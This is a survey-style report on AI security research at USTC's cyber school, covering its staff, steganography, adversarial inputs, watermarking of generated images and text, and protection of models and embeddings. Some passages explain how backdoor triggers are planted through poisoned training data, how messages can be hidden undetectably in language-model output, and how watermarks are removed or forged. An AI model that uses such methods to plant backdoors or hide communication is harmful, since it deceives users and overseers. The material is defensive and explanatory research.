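# AI Security Research at the USTC School of Cyber Science and Technology

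## The school, its researchers and their background in information hiding

The School of Cyber Science and Technology is part of the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC), a public university in Hefei, the capital of Anhui province. The school teaches and researches cybersecurity, and a good deal of its research now concerns AI. Professors Nenghai Yu and Weiming Zhang, whose group does much of the AI work, came to it from information hiding, the study of placing data inside other data, such as an image or a text, without visible change. Members of the group now put hidden marks in the output of image generators, protect models and private data against copying, and build detectors for forged faces.

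### The school within USTC

USTC dates from September 1958. Its annual report on undergraduate teaching, *中国科学技术大学2023-2024学年本科教学质量报告* (2024), links the founding to "two bombs, one satellite", China's programme to build nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite.

The school's public record starts on 16 September 2017, when the central government's cyberspace office and the Ministry of Education chose USTC and six other universities for a project to build "first-class" cybersecurity schools. The university's newspaper, Zhongguo Keda Bao (2017), reported that experts had scored the applicants and that the project would run until 2027 and aimed to produce four to six world-class schools. The other six universities included Wuhan University, Beihang University and a university of the Chinese military's Strategic Support Force, the branch then responsible for cyber operations.

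The title's value is a little unclear. Cary (2021), in *China's CyberAI Talent Pipeline*, a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), judged that it brought prestige and no other apparent benefit. The rules behind it seem to offer more. They let cybersecurity undergraduates enter the chosen schools without the usual graduate entrance examination, and they arrange government and private funding, according to *Notice on the Publication of Management Methods for the Demonstration Project*, CSET's translation of the 2017 text. Cary adds that in 2017 USTC and Shanghai Jiao Tong University signed an agreement with the Strategic Support Force to help supply it with trained people.

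By September 2019, USTC staff were giving the school as their address, including Qibin Sun, a specialist in the security of video, images and audio. His USTC staff page, *孙启彬* (2019), also lists him as dean, since 2018, of a cyberspace research institute at the university. The school is separate from USTC's schools of computer science and data science. Zhongguo Keda Bao (2023) counted all three separately among the eight departments that sent students to a summer AI camp.

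AI is only one of the subjects studied at the school. When Cary surveyed USTC's cybersecurity programme in 2021, more than ten full-time professors were working on quantum cryptography, quantum computing and related fields. Cary also found three professors outside the Yu and Zhang group whose work involved AI. Lirong Dai studied attacks on deep learning systems and defences against them, while Jie Wang and Ming Zhu applied machine learning to network security. USTC's *廖勇* (2022) lists Yong Liao, whose fields are cybersecurity and big data, as a professor in the school. He previously worked for Microsoft, Boeing-Narus, Symantec and a Chinese state electronics group.

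Teaching was slower to combine the two fields. In 2021, students could take classes in AI and classes in cybersecurity, but Cary found none that combined them. In spring 2022, USTC professor Xianghang Mi listed AI security and privacy among the "emerging areas" of his introductory cybersecurity course (Mi, 2022, *Introduction to CyberSecurity, Spring 2022, USTC*). That fall, his graduate seminar on recent security papers included the security of machine learning (Mi, 2022, *The Frontier of Cybersecurity Research, Fall 2022, USTC*). Both course pages give Mi's affiliation as USTC without naming a school, so they don't show whether he belonged to this one.

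### The Yu and Zhang group

Yu and Zhang are professors in the school and jointly supervise many of their doctoral students. Yu is also interested in networks. He and Kaiping Xue, another professor, supervised Lutong Chen, who received his doctorate from the school in December 2024. According to USTC's *陈鲁同*, Chen now works as an engineer in the university's network centre and researches network security and quantum networks.

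Kejiang Chen joined the group as a doctoral student in 2015, finished in 2020 and stayed for two years as a postdoctoral researcher. In late 2024 he listed his post as research associate and his interests as data hiding, adversarial learning, deepfake detection and privacy protection. These interests cover nearly all of the group's AI work, and his publication list is the best single record of how that work broadened.

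Wenbo Zhou received his doctorate in signal and information processing from USTC in 2019. He spent two years as a postdoctoral researcher in the university's School of Information Science and Technology, moved to the cyber school in August 2021 and became an associate professor there in April 2024. He works on both generating and detecting synthetic media. According to his USTC staff page, *Wenbo Zhou*, he led the team that came second in Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge. The page also credits him with developing DeepFaceLab, a popular open-source face-swapping program, and with a digital double of the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen that was first shown at a Beijing technology forum in May 2023.

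Han Fang works on watermarks, hidden marks that identify the origin or owner of something. He completed his doctorate under Yu and Zhang in 2021, then went to the National University of Singapore as a postdoctoral researcher and stayed until December 2025. He is now back in Hefei as a tenure-track professor in the school. His listed interests include watermarking, adversarial machine learning and the security of AI agents.

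Some graduates did not return to the school. Jie Zhang earned his doctorate there in 2022 with a series of papers on protecting models from theft, then worked at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. In August 2024 he joined a research centre of A*STAR, Singapore's public research agency, and he still publishes with his former supervisors. Kai Zeng, who worked on steganography with Chen, finished at USTC in 2024 and then became a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Siena. His profile at the university's VIPP Group lists his interests as information hiding and multimedia security.

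The group also has long-standing ties to Microsoft. Zhou has been a visiting scholar at Microsoft Research Asia, its research lab in China, under the StarTrack programme. Between 2020 and 2024, Jie Zhang wrote at least six papers with Microsoft researcher Dongdong Chen, three of them about watermarks for models. Dongdong Chen also co-authored Kejiang Chen's work on hiding messages in synthetic speech. Researchers at USTC and Microsoft jointly developed EmbMarker, a watermark for companies that sell access to text-processing models.

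Because many papers are shared, this report counts a paper as the school's when at least one author lists the school or one of two laboratories, the CAS Key Laboratory of Electromagnetic Space Information and the Anhui Province Key Laboratory of Digital Security. The laboratories are included because authors in the group often list one next to the university or instead of the school. CAS is the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the national research body that runs USTC, and "key laboratory" is a status that a national or provincial body confers on a research unit. If other authors list another institution, such as Microsoft or a university in Singapore, the paper is joint work. PIMoG, a 2022 method for training watermarks to survive being photographed from a screen, is joint work because Fang was in Singapore by then and Weiming Zhang was one of his co-authors. A paper that Jie Zhang writes only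 with Singapore colleagues does not count as the school's, even if it draws on what he learned in Hefei.

### Hidden messages

Steganography is hiding a message so that an observer cannot tell it is there. In the simplest version, the sender takes a greyscale photograph, whose pixels have values from 0 to 255, and overwrites the last binary digit of each value with one bit of an encrypted message. A pixel of value 100 may become 101, a change that nobody looking at the picture will see.

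A computer may, though. Steganalysis is detecting hidden messages from the statistical traces they leave, and overwriting last digits leaves a trace that anyone can find by counting pixels. Suppose the photograph has 900 pixels of value 100 and 500 of value 101. Encrypted bits are about half zeros and half ones, so after the overwriting each value has about 700 pixels. The same levelling, which ordinary photographs do not show, happens to 102 and 103, 104 and 105, and so on through the range.

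One answer is to change fewer pixels and to choose them well. In adaptive steganography the sender gives every pixel $i$ a cost $\rho_i$, high in a smooth sky, where a change stands out statistically, and low in gravel or leaves. The sender then looks for the probabilities of change $\pi_i$ that make the total expected cost $\sum_i \pi_i\rho_i$ as small as possible while the picture still carries the whole message. If each pixel either changes or stays as it is, the solution is

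$$\pi_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{\lambda\rho_i}},$$

where the sender adjusts $\lambda$ until the message just fits. With $\lambda=1$, a gravel pixel of cost 0.5 changes about 38% of the time and a sky pixel of cost 5 less than 1% of the time. Everything then depends on good costs, and these were Chen's first subject: the earliest paper on Chen's list, from 2016, is about defining them.

A watermark can use the same kind of small change for a different purpose. A company might hide a staff number in whatever its monitors display, so that a leaked photograph of a screen can be traced to the person who took it. The mark need not be secret, since the staff may well know about it, but it must be robust, meaning that it survives accidental or deliberate changes to its carrier. A photograph of a screen is tilted, unevenly lit and covered in ripple patterns, and the staff number has to remain readable despite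 these distortions. Fang's 2019 paper with Zhang, Yu and others, *Screen Shooting Resilient Watermarking*, addresses this problem.

### From hidden messages to attacks on models

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a model fail. The arithmetic is easiest to see in a very simple classifier, one that multiplies each number $x_i$ in a picture by a weight $w_i$, adds up the results, and answers "dog" if the sum is positive and "cat" if it is negative. An attacker shifts every number by the same tiny amount $\epsilon$, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. The sum then grows by

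$$\epsilon\sum_i |w_i|.$$

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If they run from 0 to 1 and the weights have an average size of 0.01, changing each number by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, can raise the weighted sum by about 5.9. A cat picture that scored −3 would then score +2.9, and the classifier would label it "dog". Real networks are more complex, but an attacker who can compute how the output responds to each pixel can use those responses in place of the weights.

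Planting a backdoor requires access at an earlier stage, such as training. A backdoor is a behaviour built into a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For example, an attacker might add pictures of stop signs with a small yellow square to the training data and label them as speed limit signs. The finished model reads normal stop signs correctly and passes its tests, but misreads any stop sign with a yellow square. The trigger can also be invisible, and skill in information hiding helps in designing one. Jie Zhang, Yu, Weiming Zhang and others published a backdoor attack with an invisible trigger in 2022.

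Hiding a message in a picture and fooling a classifier are similar mathematical problems. In both, someone changes the input as inconspicuously as possible while making the picture carry the message or the classifier give the wrong answer. A steganographer has to get past the statistical tests an opponent will run. Someone attacking a classifier often cares only that people see nothing odd, and so may leave traces that a steganalyst would know how to look for. Steganography also differs in needing a recipient who can read the hidden message.

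Chen's publications moved from information hiding to adversarial inputs over several years. All six papers from 2016 to 2018 concern data hidden in images or three-dimensional models. A 2019 paper presents a defence for classifiers of three-dimensional shapes against adversarial inputs. Chen was an intern at Alibaba in the second half of that year and published a paper on training networks to resist such inputs in 2020, so the earlier work on information hiding was probably not the only influence. Another 2020 paper directly combines the two subjects, using adversarial changes to get hidden messages past steganalysis. By then the detectors were also neural networks and had the same weaknesses. A paper on detecting adversarial examples followed in 2021.

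Image and text generators provided another way to hide messages. Nobody could prove that a method of hiding messages in photographs was safe, because nobody knows the exact statistics of photographs. A generative model, however, computes the probability of everything it might produce. Suppose a language model gives the next word as "red" with probability one half, and "blue" and "green" with probability one quarter each. The sender uses the bits of the encrypted message to pick the word, with 0 for "red", 10 for "blue" and 11 for "green". Encrypted bits look like coin tosses, so each word comes up exactly as often as it would without a hidden message. A recipient with the same model, the same prompt and the key can read the bits back. In 2021, Chen, Zhang, Yu and others published a method for synthetic speech that preserves the model's distribution in this way.

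If a message can be hidden this way without disturbing the output, so can a watermark identifying its source. A watermark is performance-lossless when no efficient test can distinguish marked output from the model's ordinary output. Steganographers have long required the same of hidden messages. In 2024, Chen, Fang, Zhang, Yu and two co-authors claimed this property for Gaussian Shading, a watermark for image generators.

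## Marking images and text so that their source can be traced

The Yu and Zhang group has worked on two ways for a company that runs an image generator to watermark its pictures. The company can add the mark to each finished picture or build it in while the picture is being generated. The first method works on any image, including photographs and scanned drawings, but it always alters pixels. The second can avoid this because no unmarked original exists, but it works only for pictures the company generates.

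Companies also have legal reasons to mark their output. The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic content in a machine-readable form. China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require a label in the file's metadata and a visible one where the content could mislead people. A watermark in the picture itself may survive a screenshot, which removes metadata.

### Finished images

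In 2019, Fang and his co-authors developed a watermark for photographed screens. They studied the distortions that a screen and a camera cause, then hid the mark around distinctive points that software can find again in the photograph. Their method used no neural networks. In later methods, one network writes the mark, another reads it, and the two are trained together with a distortion step between them.

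JPEG compression is hard to train with because it rounds numbers. Training depends on calculating how a small change in each pixel affects the error in reading the mark, and after rounding, most small changes have no effect. A smooth approximation of JPEG avoids this problem but is inexact. MBRS, which Zhaoyang Jia, Fang and Zhang published in 2021, therefore switches between real and simulated compression from one small batch of training images to the next. PIMoG (2022) instead simulates the distortions caused by photographing a screen.

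Methods that read a mark from a photograph of a picture or screen usually need the edges of that picture or screen to straighten the photograph first, but someone leaking a confidential drawing may photograph only half of it. *RoPaSS* (Ma, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gets around this by making the mark symmetric. A network produces one small tile, and mirrored copies of it cover the image in a four-by-four grid. The copies mirror each other around nine points, and other networks use this symmetry to work out how to straighten a partial photograph.

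With half the image in the frame, RoPaSS read over 93% of the bits correctly from the front and over 86% at an angle of 30 degrees. That means about two to four wrong bits in its 30-bit message, so a company would have to look for the closest staff number instead of reading it directly. When Ma and colleagues photographed whole images from 60 centimetres, Fang's older scheme read 83.4% of the bits correctly, PIMoG 94.2% and RoPaSS 95.0%.

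A mark strong enough to survive being photographed tends to degrade the picture. *NiMark* (Wu, Liao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that leaves the picture unchanged. Fang is a co-author, but no author lists USTC as an affiliation, so the paper isn't the school's work.

### Gaussian Shading

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. In Stable Diffusion, the model used in most of the group's tests, the noise starts out in a latent representation, a compact array of numbers from which the model produces the image. For a 512 by 512 pixel image, the array holds 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers. The program normally draws each number from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve centred on zero. *Gaussian Shading* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) uses the watermark to determine whether each number is positive or negative, but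 still chooses its size at random.

Suppose the operator assigns each user a 256-bit number. The program repeats the number 64 times, which fills all 16,384 positions, and encrypts the result with a stream cipher. The cipher combines the repeated number with a long run of random-looking bits derived from a secret key, so even a number made entirely of zeros comes out looking like coin tosses. The encrypted bits then choose the noise:

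$$z = \mathrm{ppf}\!\left(\frac{u+i}{2^l}\right).$$

Here $l$ is how many bits each position carries, $i$ is the number those bits form, and $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The function $\mathrm{ppf}(p)$ gives the value below which a share $p$ of the bell curve lies. In the main tests $l=1$, so $i$ is 0 or 1. If $i=1$ and $u=0.3$, then $z=\mathrm{ppf}(0.65)\approx 0.385$. With one bit per position, $z$ is positive when the bit is 1 and negative when it is 0. About half of the encrypted bits are ones, so the numbers together follow the ordinary bell curve.

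The model now generates the picture as usual. To read the mark, the operator runs the process backwards, a step known as inversion, and estimates the starting noise. The estimate is rough, partly because people rarely pass on the prompt with a picture, so the operator has to use an empty one. Each estimated number gives back a bit through

$$i=\lfloor 2^l\,\mathrm{cdf}(z)\rfloor,$$

where cdf is the reverse of ppf and the brackets mean rounding down. For 0.385 this is 1.3 rounded down, or 1. If the estimate had drifted to −0.1, the answer would be 0, which is wrong. The operator then decrypts the bits and lets the 64 copies of each one vote. Even if 30% of the copies were wrong, independently of each other, a vote would fail less than once in a thousand times.

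An unmarked picture matches about half of the bits by chance, on average. To keep false positives below one in a million unmarked pictures, the operator has to require a match on about 65% of the 256 bits. Comparing a picture with a million users' numbers gives a million chances for a lucky match, so the requirement rises to about 72%.

Yang, Zeng and colleagues also prove that the mark is performance-lossless, by showing that a fast program that could tell marked pictures from ordinary ones would break the cipher. Someone with such a program could take a string of bits that is either cipher output or truly random, use it to choose the starting noise, generate a picture and run the program on it. Cipher output produces a marked picture and random bits produce an ordinary one, so the result would show which kind of string it was. Nobody knows a fast way to tell random bits from the output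 of ChaCha20, the cipher in Gaussian Shading.

The tests used 1,000 pictures per method and nine kinds of distortion, including compression, cropping, blur and added noise. At a false positive rate of one in a million, the operator detected about 99.7% of the distorted pictures and read about 97% of the bits correctly. Tree-Ring, an earlier watermark that draws a pattern into the starting noise, had a detection rate of about 90%. The mark barely changed image quality as measured by FID, a distance between two sets of pictures based on features that a neural network extracts. The FID was 25.20 with the mark and 25.23 without it.

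### One key for many pictures

The proof covers a single picture, or many pictures if each has a fresh key. If the key and user number stay the same, the cipher produces the same 16,384 bits every time, so all of that user's pictures start from noise with the same pattern of positive and negative values. This makes the pictures too similar as a set, even though each one looks ordinary by itself.

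In *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models*, Gunn, Zhao and Song (2024) tested Gaussian Shading with one fixed key and measured an FID of 69.93, compared with 63.46 for unmarked pictures. They also concluded from the original code that its FID test had drawn a new key for every picture. Doing so matches the proof but is difficult in a real service, because a picture found online doesn't come with its key. The operator would have to store all the keys and find the right one.

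Gunn and colleagues' own method, the PRC watermark, needs only one key. PRC stands for pseudorandom code, which *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) had introduced earlier that year. The key is a long list of secret rules about a string of bits. A rule might require, for example, that positions 12, 4,071 and 15,300 together contain an even number of ones. Every picture gets a newly drawn string that obeys most of the rules, and the string sets the signs of the starting noise. A random string obeys only about half the rules, so the operator can detect the mark by counting how many are obeyed. To an outsider without the key, the strings should look random, however many the outsider collects.

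That last claim depends on an unproved but widely used assumption. According to *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (2026), known codes of this kind rely on it being hard to solve a large system of even-or-odd equations when some of the given answers are wrong, a problem called "learning parity with noise".

The practical version is weaker than the theory. Gunn and colleagues used rules with three positions each, which don't meet the conditions of the proof, and they advise against relying on the scheme where undetectability is critical. Longer rules would be safer but easier to damage. If a share $p$ of the signs comes back wrong after inversion, a three-position rule that held at the start still holds with probability

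$$\frac{1+(1-2p)^3}{2}.$$

With 20% of the signs wrong, that is about 61%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Voting among 64 copies easily handles the same damage.

*Gaussian Shading++* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines the two methods. Half of the starting noise carries a 32-bit random seed in a pseudorandom code. The other half uses ordinary Gaussian Shading to carry the user's number, encrypted with a stream derived from the seed and a fixed secret key. Each picture gets a new seed and therefore a new stream, so the operator never has to change the key. Each bit of the user's number now has 32 copies instead of 64.

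Gaussian Shading++ also weights each vote by its reliability, so an estimate of 2 counts about 17 times as much as an estimate of 0.1. Gaussian Shading gives every copy one vote, even though an estimate of 0.1 is much more likely than an estimate of 2 to have come from a negative number. The weighting helps when users change the guidance scale, which sets how closely the picture should follow the prompt. At a scale of 15, the highest tested, Gaussian Shading++ detected 78% of blurred pictures and the PRC watermark detected 43%.

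The seed is still the weak point. If the operator recovers it incorrectly, the stream is also wrong and the other half becomes unreadable, no matter how many good copies it holds. Certain neural compressors caused this failure in marked pictures, while the original Gaussian Shading survived the same compression.

### Variety, rotation and edits

*T2SMark* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) takes another approach to reusing a key. Starting values near zero cause most of the trouble, since a small error flips their sign, so the method puts the mark only in values beyond ±0.674, which make up half of the bell curve, and fills the middle at random. It uses a fixed master key to hide a random 16-bit session key in one quarter of the noise, then uses the session key to hide the user's 256-bit number in the rest.

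The researchers used one fixed key throughout the comparison. They measured variety by how much pictures from the same prompt differed from each other. To test secrecy, they trained a neural network to tell marked pictures from unmarked ones, a task on which guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Method | Detected after distortion | Bits correct after distortion | Variety (unmarked: 0.707) | Network's accuracy |
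|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian Shading | 99.8% | 95.5% | 0.645 | 99.4% |
| PRC watermark | 29.4% | 50.2% | 0.707 | 53.2% |
| T2SMark | 99.8% | 97.5% | 0.707 | 57.8% |

The set-up may account for much of the PRC watermark's poor result of 29%. Yang, Zhang and colleagues detected the same watermark in 85% to 99% of distorted pictures, but they used milder distortions, such as JPEG at quality 70 instead of 25, and a slower, more exact inversion. An operator who can use the more exact inversion would probably get results closer to theirs, at least on lightly edited pictures.

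The network's 99.4% on Gaussian Shading is stronger evidence than the FID results, because FID can miss a pattern that a network trained to look for it finds almost every time. The FID results also conflict. T2SMark reports that using a fixed key significantly worsens FID, while Gaussian Shading++ reports no significant worsening.

T2SMark isn't performance-lossless either. The master key always selects the same positions for the session key, and those positions always hold large values, which leaves a faint statistical trace. A 16-bit session key has only 65,536 possible values, so a user who makes about 300 pictures has an even chance of getting the same key twice. Yang, Fang and colleagues consider 16 bits enough for practical use and found that longer keys made the mark less robust. An outside comparison, *PGID* (2026), had to set T2SMark's detection threshold separately for each of two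 image generators, so an operator can't simply reuse one model's threshold for another.

None of these methods works well on rotated pictures. If someone rotates a picture by 30 degrees, the recovered noise no longer lines up with the positions in the key. In *SynTag*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2025) retrained the last part of the generator, which converts the latent representation into pixels, so that it adds a faint template to every picture. The template rotates and stretches with the picture. A second network uses the template to estimate how the picture was changed, the program reverses that change, and a short search over small shifts and angles corrects the remaining error.

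In tests with rotation, shifting, scaling and shearing, detection of Gaussian Shading rose from about 2% to 98%. The search gives unmarked pictures several chances to match, but none of the 1,000 that Fang and colleagues tried matched 80% of the bits, so a strict threshold should keep false alarms rare. However, Gaussian Shading's lossless proof doesn't apply to SynTag, because it assumes an unchanged model and SynTag retrains the generator to add a template.

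Other work from the group deals with errors in the recovered noise. *CoSDA* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the sampling to reduce inversion errors and trains a network to repair noise recovered from damaged pictures. *TAG-WM* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the errors to locate edits, with a 256-bit mark that also identifies the picture's source. Inversion is sensitive to altered pixels, which makes Gaussian Shading less robust when someone edits part of a picture but also gives a clue to where the edit was.

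### Public checking and forgery

In the schemes described so far, only the operator can read the mark, and everyone else has to trust the operator's answer. Gaussian Shading++ has a version in which the operator publishes what is needed to invert the model and read the mark, so that anyone can check it. Publishing this ends the lossless property, because anyone can then tell marked pictures from unmarked ones. It also makes framing people easier, because someone who recovers the starting noise of another user's picture can reuse it to make a different picture that carries that user's mark.

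As a defence, the operator replaces the 256-bit number with 32 bits of user information and a 224-bit digital signature that only the operator can produce. One wrong bit invalidates the signature, whereas an ordinary mark can be traced even with dozens of wrong bits. With signatures, the share of blurred pictures that Yang, Zhang and colleagues could trace fell from 97.6% to 15.8%, and the share of JPEG-compressed pictures fell from 97.2% to 72.2%. The share of undamaged pictures barely fell, to 99.4%.

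In return, forgery became harder for people without the right model. When the forger used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the operator used 2.1, the success rate of forgery fell from 89% to 36%. When both used the same model, it fell only from 94% to 84%, because the signature covers the user's information and not the picture, so a copied signature is still valid. The signature stops only forgeries that damage some of the bits. That is very little protection for an operator whose model is public, and losing the ability to trace an image after a simple blur seems a lot to give up for it.

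### Text

Text has less room for a watermark than a picture does, because few words in a sentence can change without anyone noticing. The group's work on marking text goes back to context-aware lexical substitution, a 2022 method that marks finished text by swapping words. Take the sentence "The committee rejected the plan after a long meeting." A thesaurus might list "elongated" as a synonym for "long", but that word describes shape rather than duration. A language model that uses the whole sentence as context would suggest "lengthy", and the program can then use "long" for 0 and "lengthy" for 1.

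The person checking the text doesn't have the original and must work out which words carry bits. The method therefore uses a word only if the model would produce the same alternatives before and after the swap. This works for copied text but fails when the text is paraphrased. For example, the paraphrase "The committee talked for hours, then turned the plan down" loses the bit because it contains neither "long" nor "lengthy".

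A language model can also mark its text while generating it. Christ and Gunn replace the random numbers used to pick each word with output from a pseudorandom code, much as the PRC watermark does with starting noise. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) reports that such codes survive a constant rate of substitutions and random deletions. A thorough paraphrase can do more damage than that, since it can change nearly every word and the word order. Short factual answers are hard to mark even without paraphrasing, because if one word has a 99% probability at each step, there is almost no randomness in which to hide a mark.

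## Protecting models, private text and personal recordings before release

A watermark in a picture can also protect the model that produced it. Suppose a company sells access to a network that removes rain from photographs. A competitor can send it thousands of rainy pictures and train a new network on the pairs of rainy and cleaned versions. This copy is called a surrogate model, and the competitor can make it without the original's weights, the numbers a network learns in training. But if every cleaned picture carries a watermark, the copy may learn to produce the watermark too.

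### Models copied through their outputs

In *Model Watermarking for Image Processing Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) use one network to hide the same image, such as a logo, in every output of an image-processing model, and another to read it back. They tested the method on models that remove rain from photographs and ribs from chest X-rays.

A surrogate picks up the mark because training pushes it to match the outputs as closely as possible. If the mark raises a certain pixel by 2 in every picture, a surrogate that leaves the mark out is wrong by 2 every time. It can remove the error by always adding 2 to that pixel. More generally, if the original model turns an input $a$ into $M(a)$ and the company releases $M(a)+\delta$, where $\delta$ is the mark, the surrogate minimizes its error by learning to produce $M(a)+\delta$.

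The logo is harder to read from a surrogate's output than from the original model's because the surrogate adds errors. The researchers therefore trained one surrogate themselves and gave the reading network extra training on its pictures. In tests on four types of surrogate network, the reading network recovered the logo in 92% to 100% of outputs with the extra training and in none without it. The researchers also trained it to return a blank image for unmarked pictures, because its results could not serve as evidence if it found the logo in every picture.

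The method fails when the surrogate is trained on pictures that have been rotated, cropped or resized, which is a routine way to add variety to training data. These changes put the logo in a different place and at a different angle each time. The surrogate can't predict the logo's position from the rainy picture, so it doesn't learn to reproduce the logo. *Deep Model Intellectual Property Protection via Deep Watermarking*, a 2021 extension of the method, acknowledged this limitation. Repeating the logo across the whole picture didn't help, because the pattern still shifts and turns.

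Zhang, Chen and colleagues responded in *Exploring Structure Consistency for Deep Model Watermarking* (2021) by tying the mark to the picture's content. Their program finds the edges in each output, and a network invisibly hides a colour along them that stands for the owner's number. When someone rotates the picture, the edges and the colour rotate together, so the surrogate can still learn where the colour belongs. For portraits, the program can use the eyes instead of edges. But a colour carries far less information than a logo. With steps of 20 on each of the three colour channels, there are roughly 2,000 colours, or about 11 bits, which is enough for a model number but not much else.

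The main test was on rain removal, with surrogates trained on rotated, cropped and resized pictures. The 2020 method failed completely. The new method recovered the mark from 95–99% of outputs in every setting except one, where the surrogate was trained to match features extracted by another network instead of pixels and the rate was 57%. Neither method found a mark in unmarked pictures.

A thief who also has unmarked pictures can weaken the mark. When half the surrogate's training data was unmarked, recovery fell to 68%. The most effective attack, which trained the surrogate to make its outputs resemble unmarked pictures, cut recovery to 43% but also made the surrogate noticeably worse at removing rain. Even 43% would be good evidence, since the owner can test hundreds of pictures and needs only some of them to show the mark.

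An attacker can also write a second watermark over the first. Zhang and colleagues could still read their edge-based mark after this, and the surrogate's quality dropped a lot. The older method may be easier to attack. *High-frequency Matters* (2023) reproduced it, recovered the mark every time, and then developed an overwriting attack and a defence.

All of this assumes the company keeps the model on its own servers. If it publishes the weights, users can run the model and skip the marking step, just as they can skip Gaussian Shading's choice of starting noise. *AquaLoRA* (2024) addresses this for customised versions of Stable Diffusion, such as those shared on the website Civitai. It puts the watermark in a LoRA, a small set of extra weights that changes how a larger model behaves. The mark is meant to protect the person who shared the model, and it can help trace misused pictures.

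*EditMark* (2025) does something similar for open language models, using model editing, a quick way of changing particular facts a model has learned. Earlier marks relied on backdoors, which are easy to notice because they pair a strange question with a strange answer. *EditMark* found that editing a made-up fact into the model as the mark was neither effective nor robust enough, because such facts were too complex for the editing techniques to insert.

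### Services that sell embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Companies sell embeddings to customers who build spam filters or news recommenders, and a customer can train a surrogate model on them. Image watermarks don't work here because the service returns no images.

*Are You Copying My Model?* (Peng, Yi and colleagues, 2023) introduces EmbMarker for such services. Four of its ten authors, Wenjun Peng, Jingwei Yi, Tong Xu and Guangzhong Sun, list USTC as their affiliation but don't name a school, so their affiliations don't show whether the paper came from the cyber school.

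The provider secretly picks 20 trigger words, each found in about 0.5% to 1% of texts, and a secret target embedding $e_t$. If a customer's text contains $k$ different trigger words, the provider mixes some of the target into the true embedding $e_o$:

$$e_p=\frac{(1-q)\,e_o+q\,e_t}{\lVert(1-q)\,e_o+q\,e_t\rVert},\qquad q=\frac{\min(k,4)}{4}.$$

The division scales the result back to length 1. The embeddings in the tests had 1,536 numbers, but two are enough to show the effect. If $e_o=(1,0)$ and $e_t=(0,1)$, one trigger word gives $q=0.25$ and a mixture of $(0.75,\,0.25)$, which becomes about $(0.95,\,0.32)$ after scaling. The customer gets something close to the true embedding. With four trigger words, the customer would get the target itself, but ordinary texts almost never contain four.

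To check a suspected copy, the provider sends it texts made of four trigger words and texts made of four other words. The provider then measures how similar each returned embedding is to the target and compares the two sets of similarities with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test gives a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the copy treated both kinds of text alike. Peng and colleagues suggest treating a p-value below 0.005 as evidence of copying.

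They trained surrogates on four collections of text. The p-values were below $10^{-5}$ for film reviews and for one set of news articles, below $10^{-6}$ for emails and below $10^{-9}$ for a second set of news articles. Surrogates trained on unmarked embeddings gave p-values above 0.03. The mark lowered the accuracy of classifiers built on the embeddings by at most about 0.2 percentage points.

A thief can try to hide the copying by moving every number in each embedding one place along the list. Customers wouldn't notice, because the similarities between texts stay the same, but the embeddings no longer point towards the provider's target. Peng and colleagues counter this by using the embedding of a secret sentence as the target. The provider asks the suspected service for that sentence's embedding, which is shifted like the others, and compares the others with it. The p-values stayed below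 the same limits.

*WARDEN* (2024) describes a later attack that removes the watermark itself. The attacker compares the provider's embeddings with those of another model, picks out texts whose embeddings look distorted, and then removes the suspected watermark's influence. The paper's defence uses several secret targets, which the provider can check separately. This gives the attacker more to find and remove, but it doesn't fix the basic weakness that anyone with a second model can look for the distortion.

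### Private text sent to a remote model

Users of a remote language model may give away secrets in what they send, as Samsung employees did when they uploaded confidential meeting records. The model could in principle work on encrypted text, but one such system, CipherGPT, needs 24 minutes and 93 GB of data traffic to produce a single token (a word or piece of a word). In *InferDPT*, Tong, Chen and colleagues (2023) propose having the user replace the words in a prompt before sending it, which takes much less time and data traffic.

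The replacement follows differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much an output can reveal about the data behind it. Let $M$ be a program that replaces words at random. It satisfies the local form of differential privacy if, for any two possible original words $x$ and $x'$ and any replacement $y$,

$$\frac{\Pr[M(x)=y]}{\Pr[M(x')=y]}\le e^{\varepsilon}.$$

When $\varepsilon$ is small, someone who sees $y$ learns little about the original word. At $\varepsilon=1$, a given replacement is at most about 2.7 times as likely for one original word as for another. At $\varepsilon=6$ the limit is about 403 times, so the formula alone guarantees very little privacy.

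InferDPT first uses a program on the user's computer to replace the words of the private document. In one example with $\varepsilon=6$, "Sam lives in downtown Boston" became "Mary lived in town Broadway". The remote model then continues the altered text, in this case by describing a woman who enjoys going to the theatre. Finally, a small language model on the user's computer takes the real document and the remote model's text, and writes a continuation that fits the real document. It reuses ideas and phrasing from the larger remote model, which never receives the original.

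The program chooses replacements with a method called RANTEXT. It adds random noise to a word's embedding and measures how far the embedding moved, a distance $D$. The candidates are all the words in the vocabulary that lie closer than $D$ to the original. A candidate at distance $d$ is then chosen with probability proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\left(1-\frac{d}{D}\right)\right).$$

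With $\varepsilon=6$, the original word has a weight of about 20, a word halfway to the edge of the candidate list about 4.5, and a word at the edge about 1. The original may therefore stay in the text, but it is usually one of many candidates. RANTEXT drops any word outside its 11,000-word vocabulary, which removes many names. The privacy guarantee is limited to words on the same candidate list, which the program draws around the original word.

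For the quality tests, the researchers took the first 50 tokens of an article as the private document and had the system write the next 100. One measure, MAUVE, scores how closely machine-written continuations resemble human ones, with higher scores being better. These are the scores at $\varepsilon=3$:

| Texts | GPT-4 with the real text | InferDPT with RANTEXT | Small local model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
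| News | 0.671 | 0.587 | 0.197 |
| Wikipedia | 0.453 | 0.274 | 0.158 |
| Scientific papers | 0.736 | 0.395 | 0.366 |

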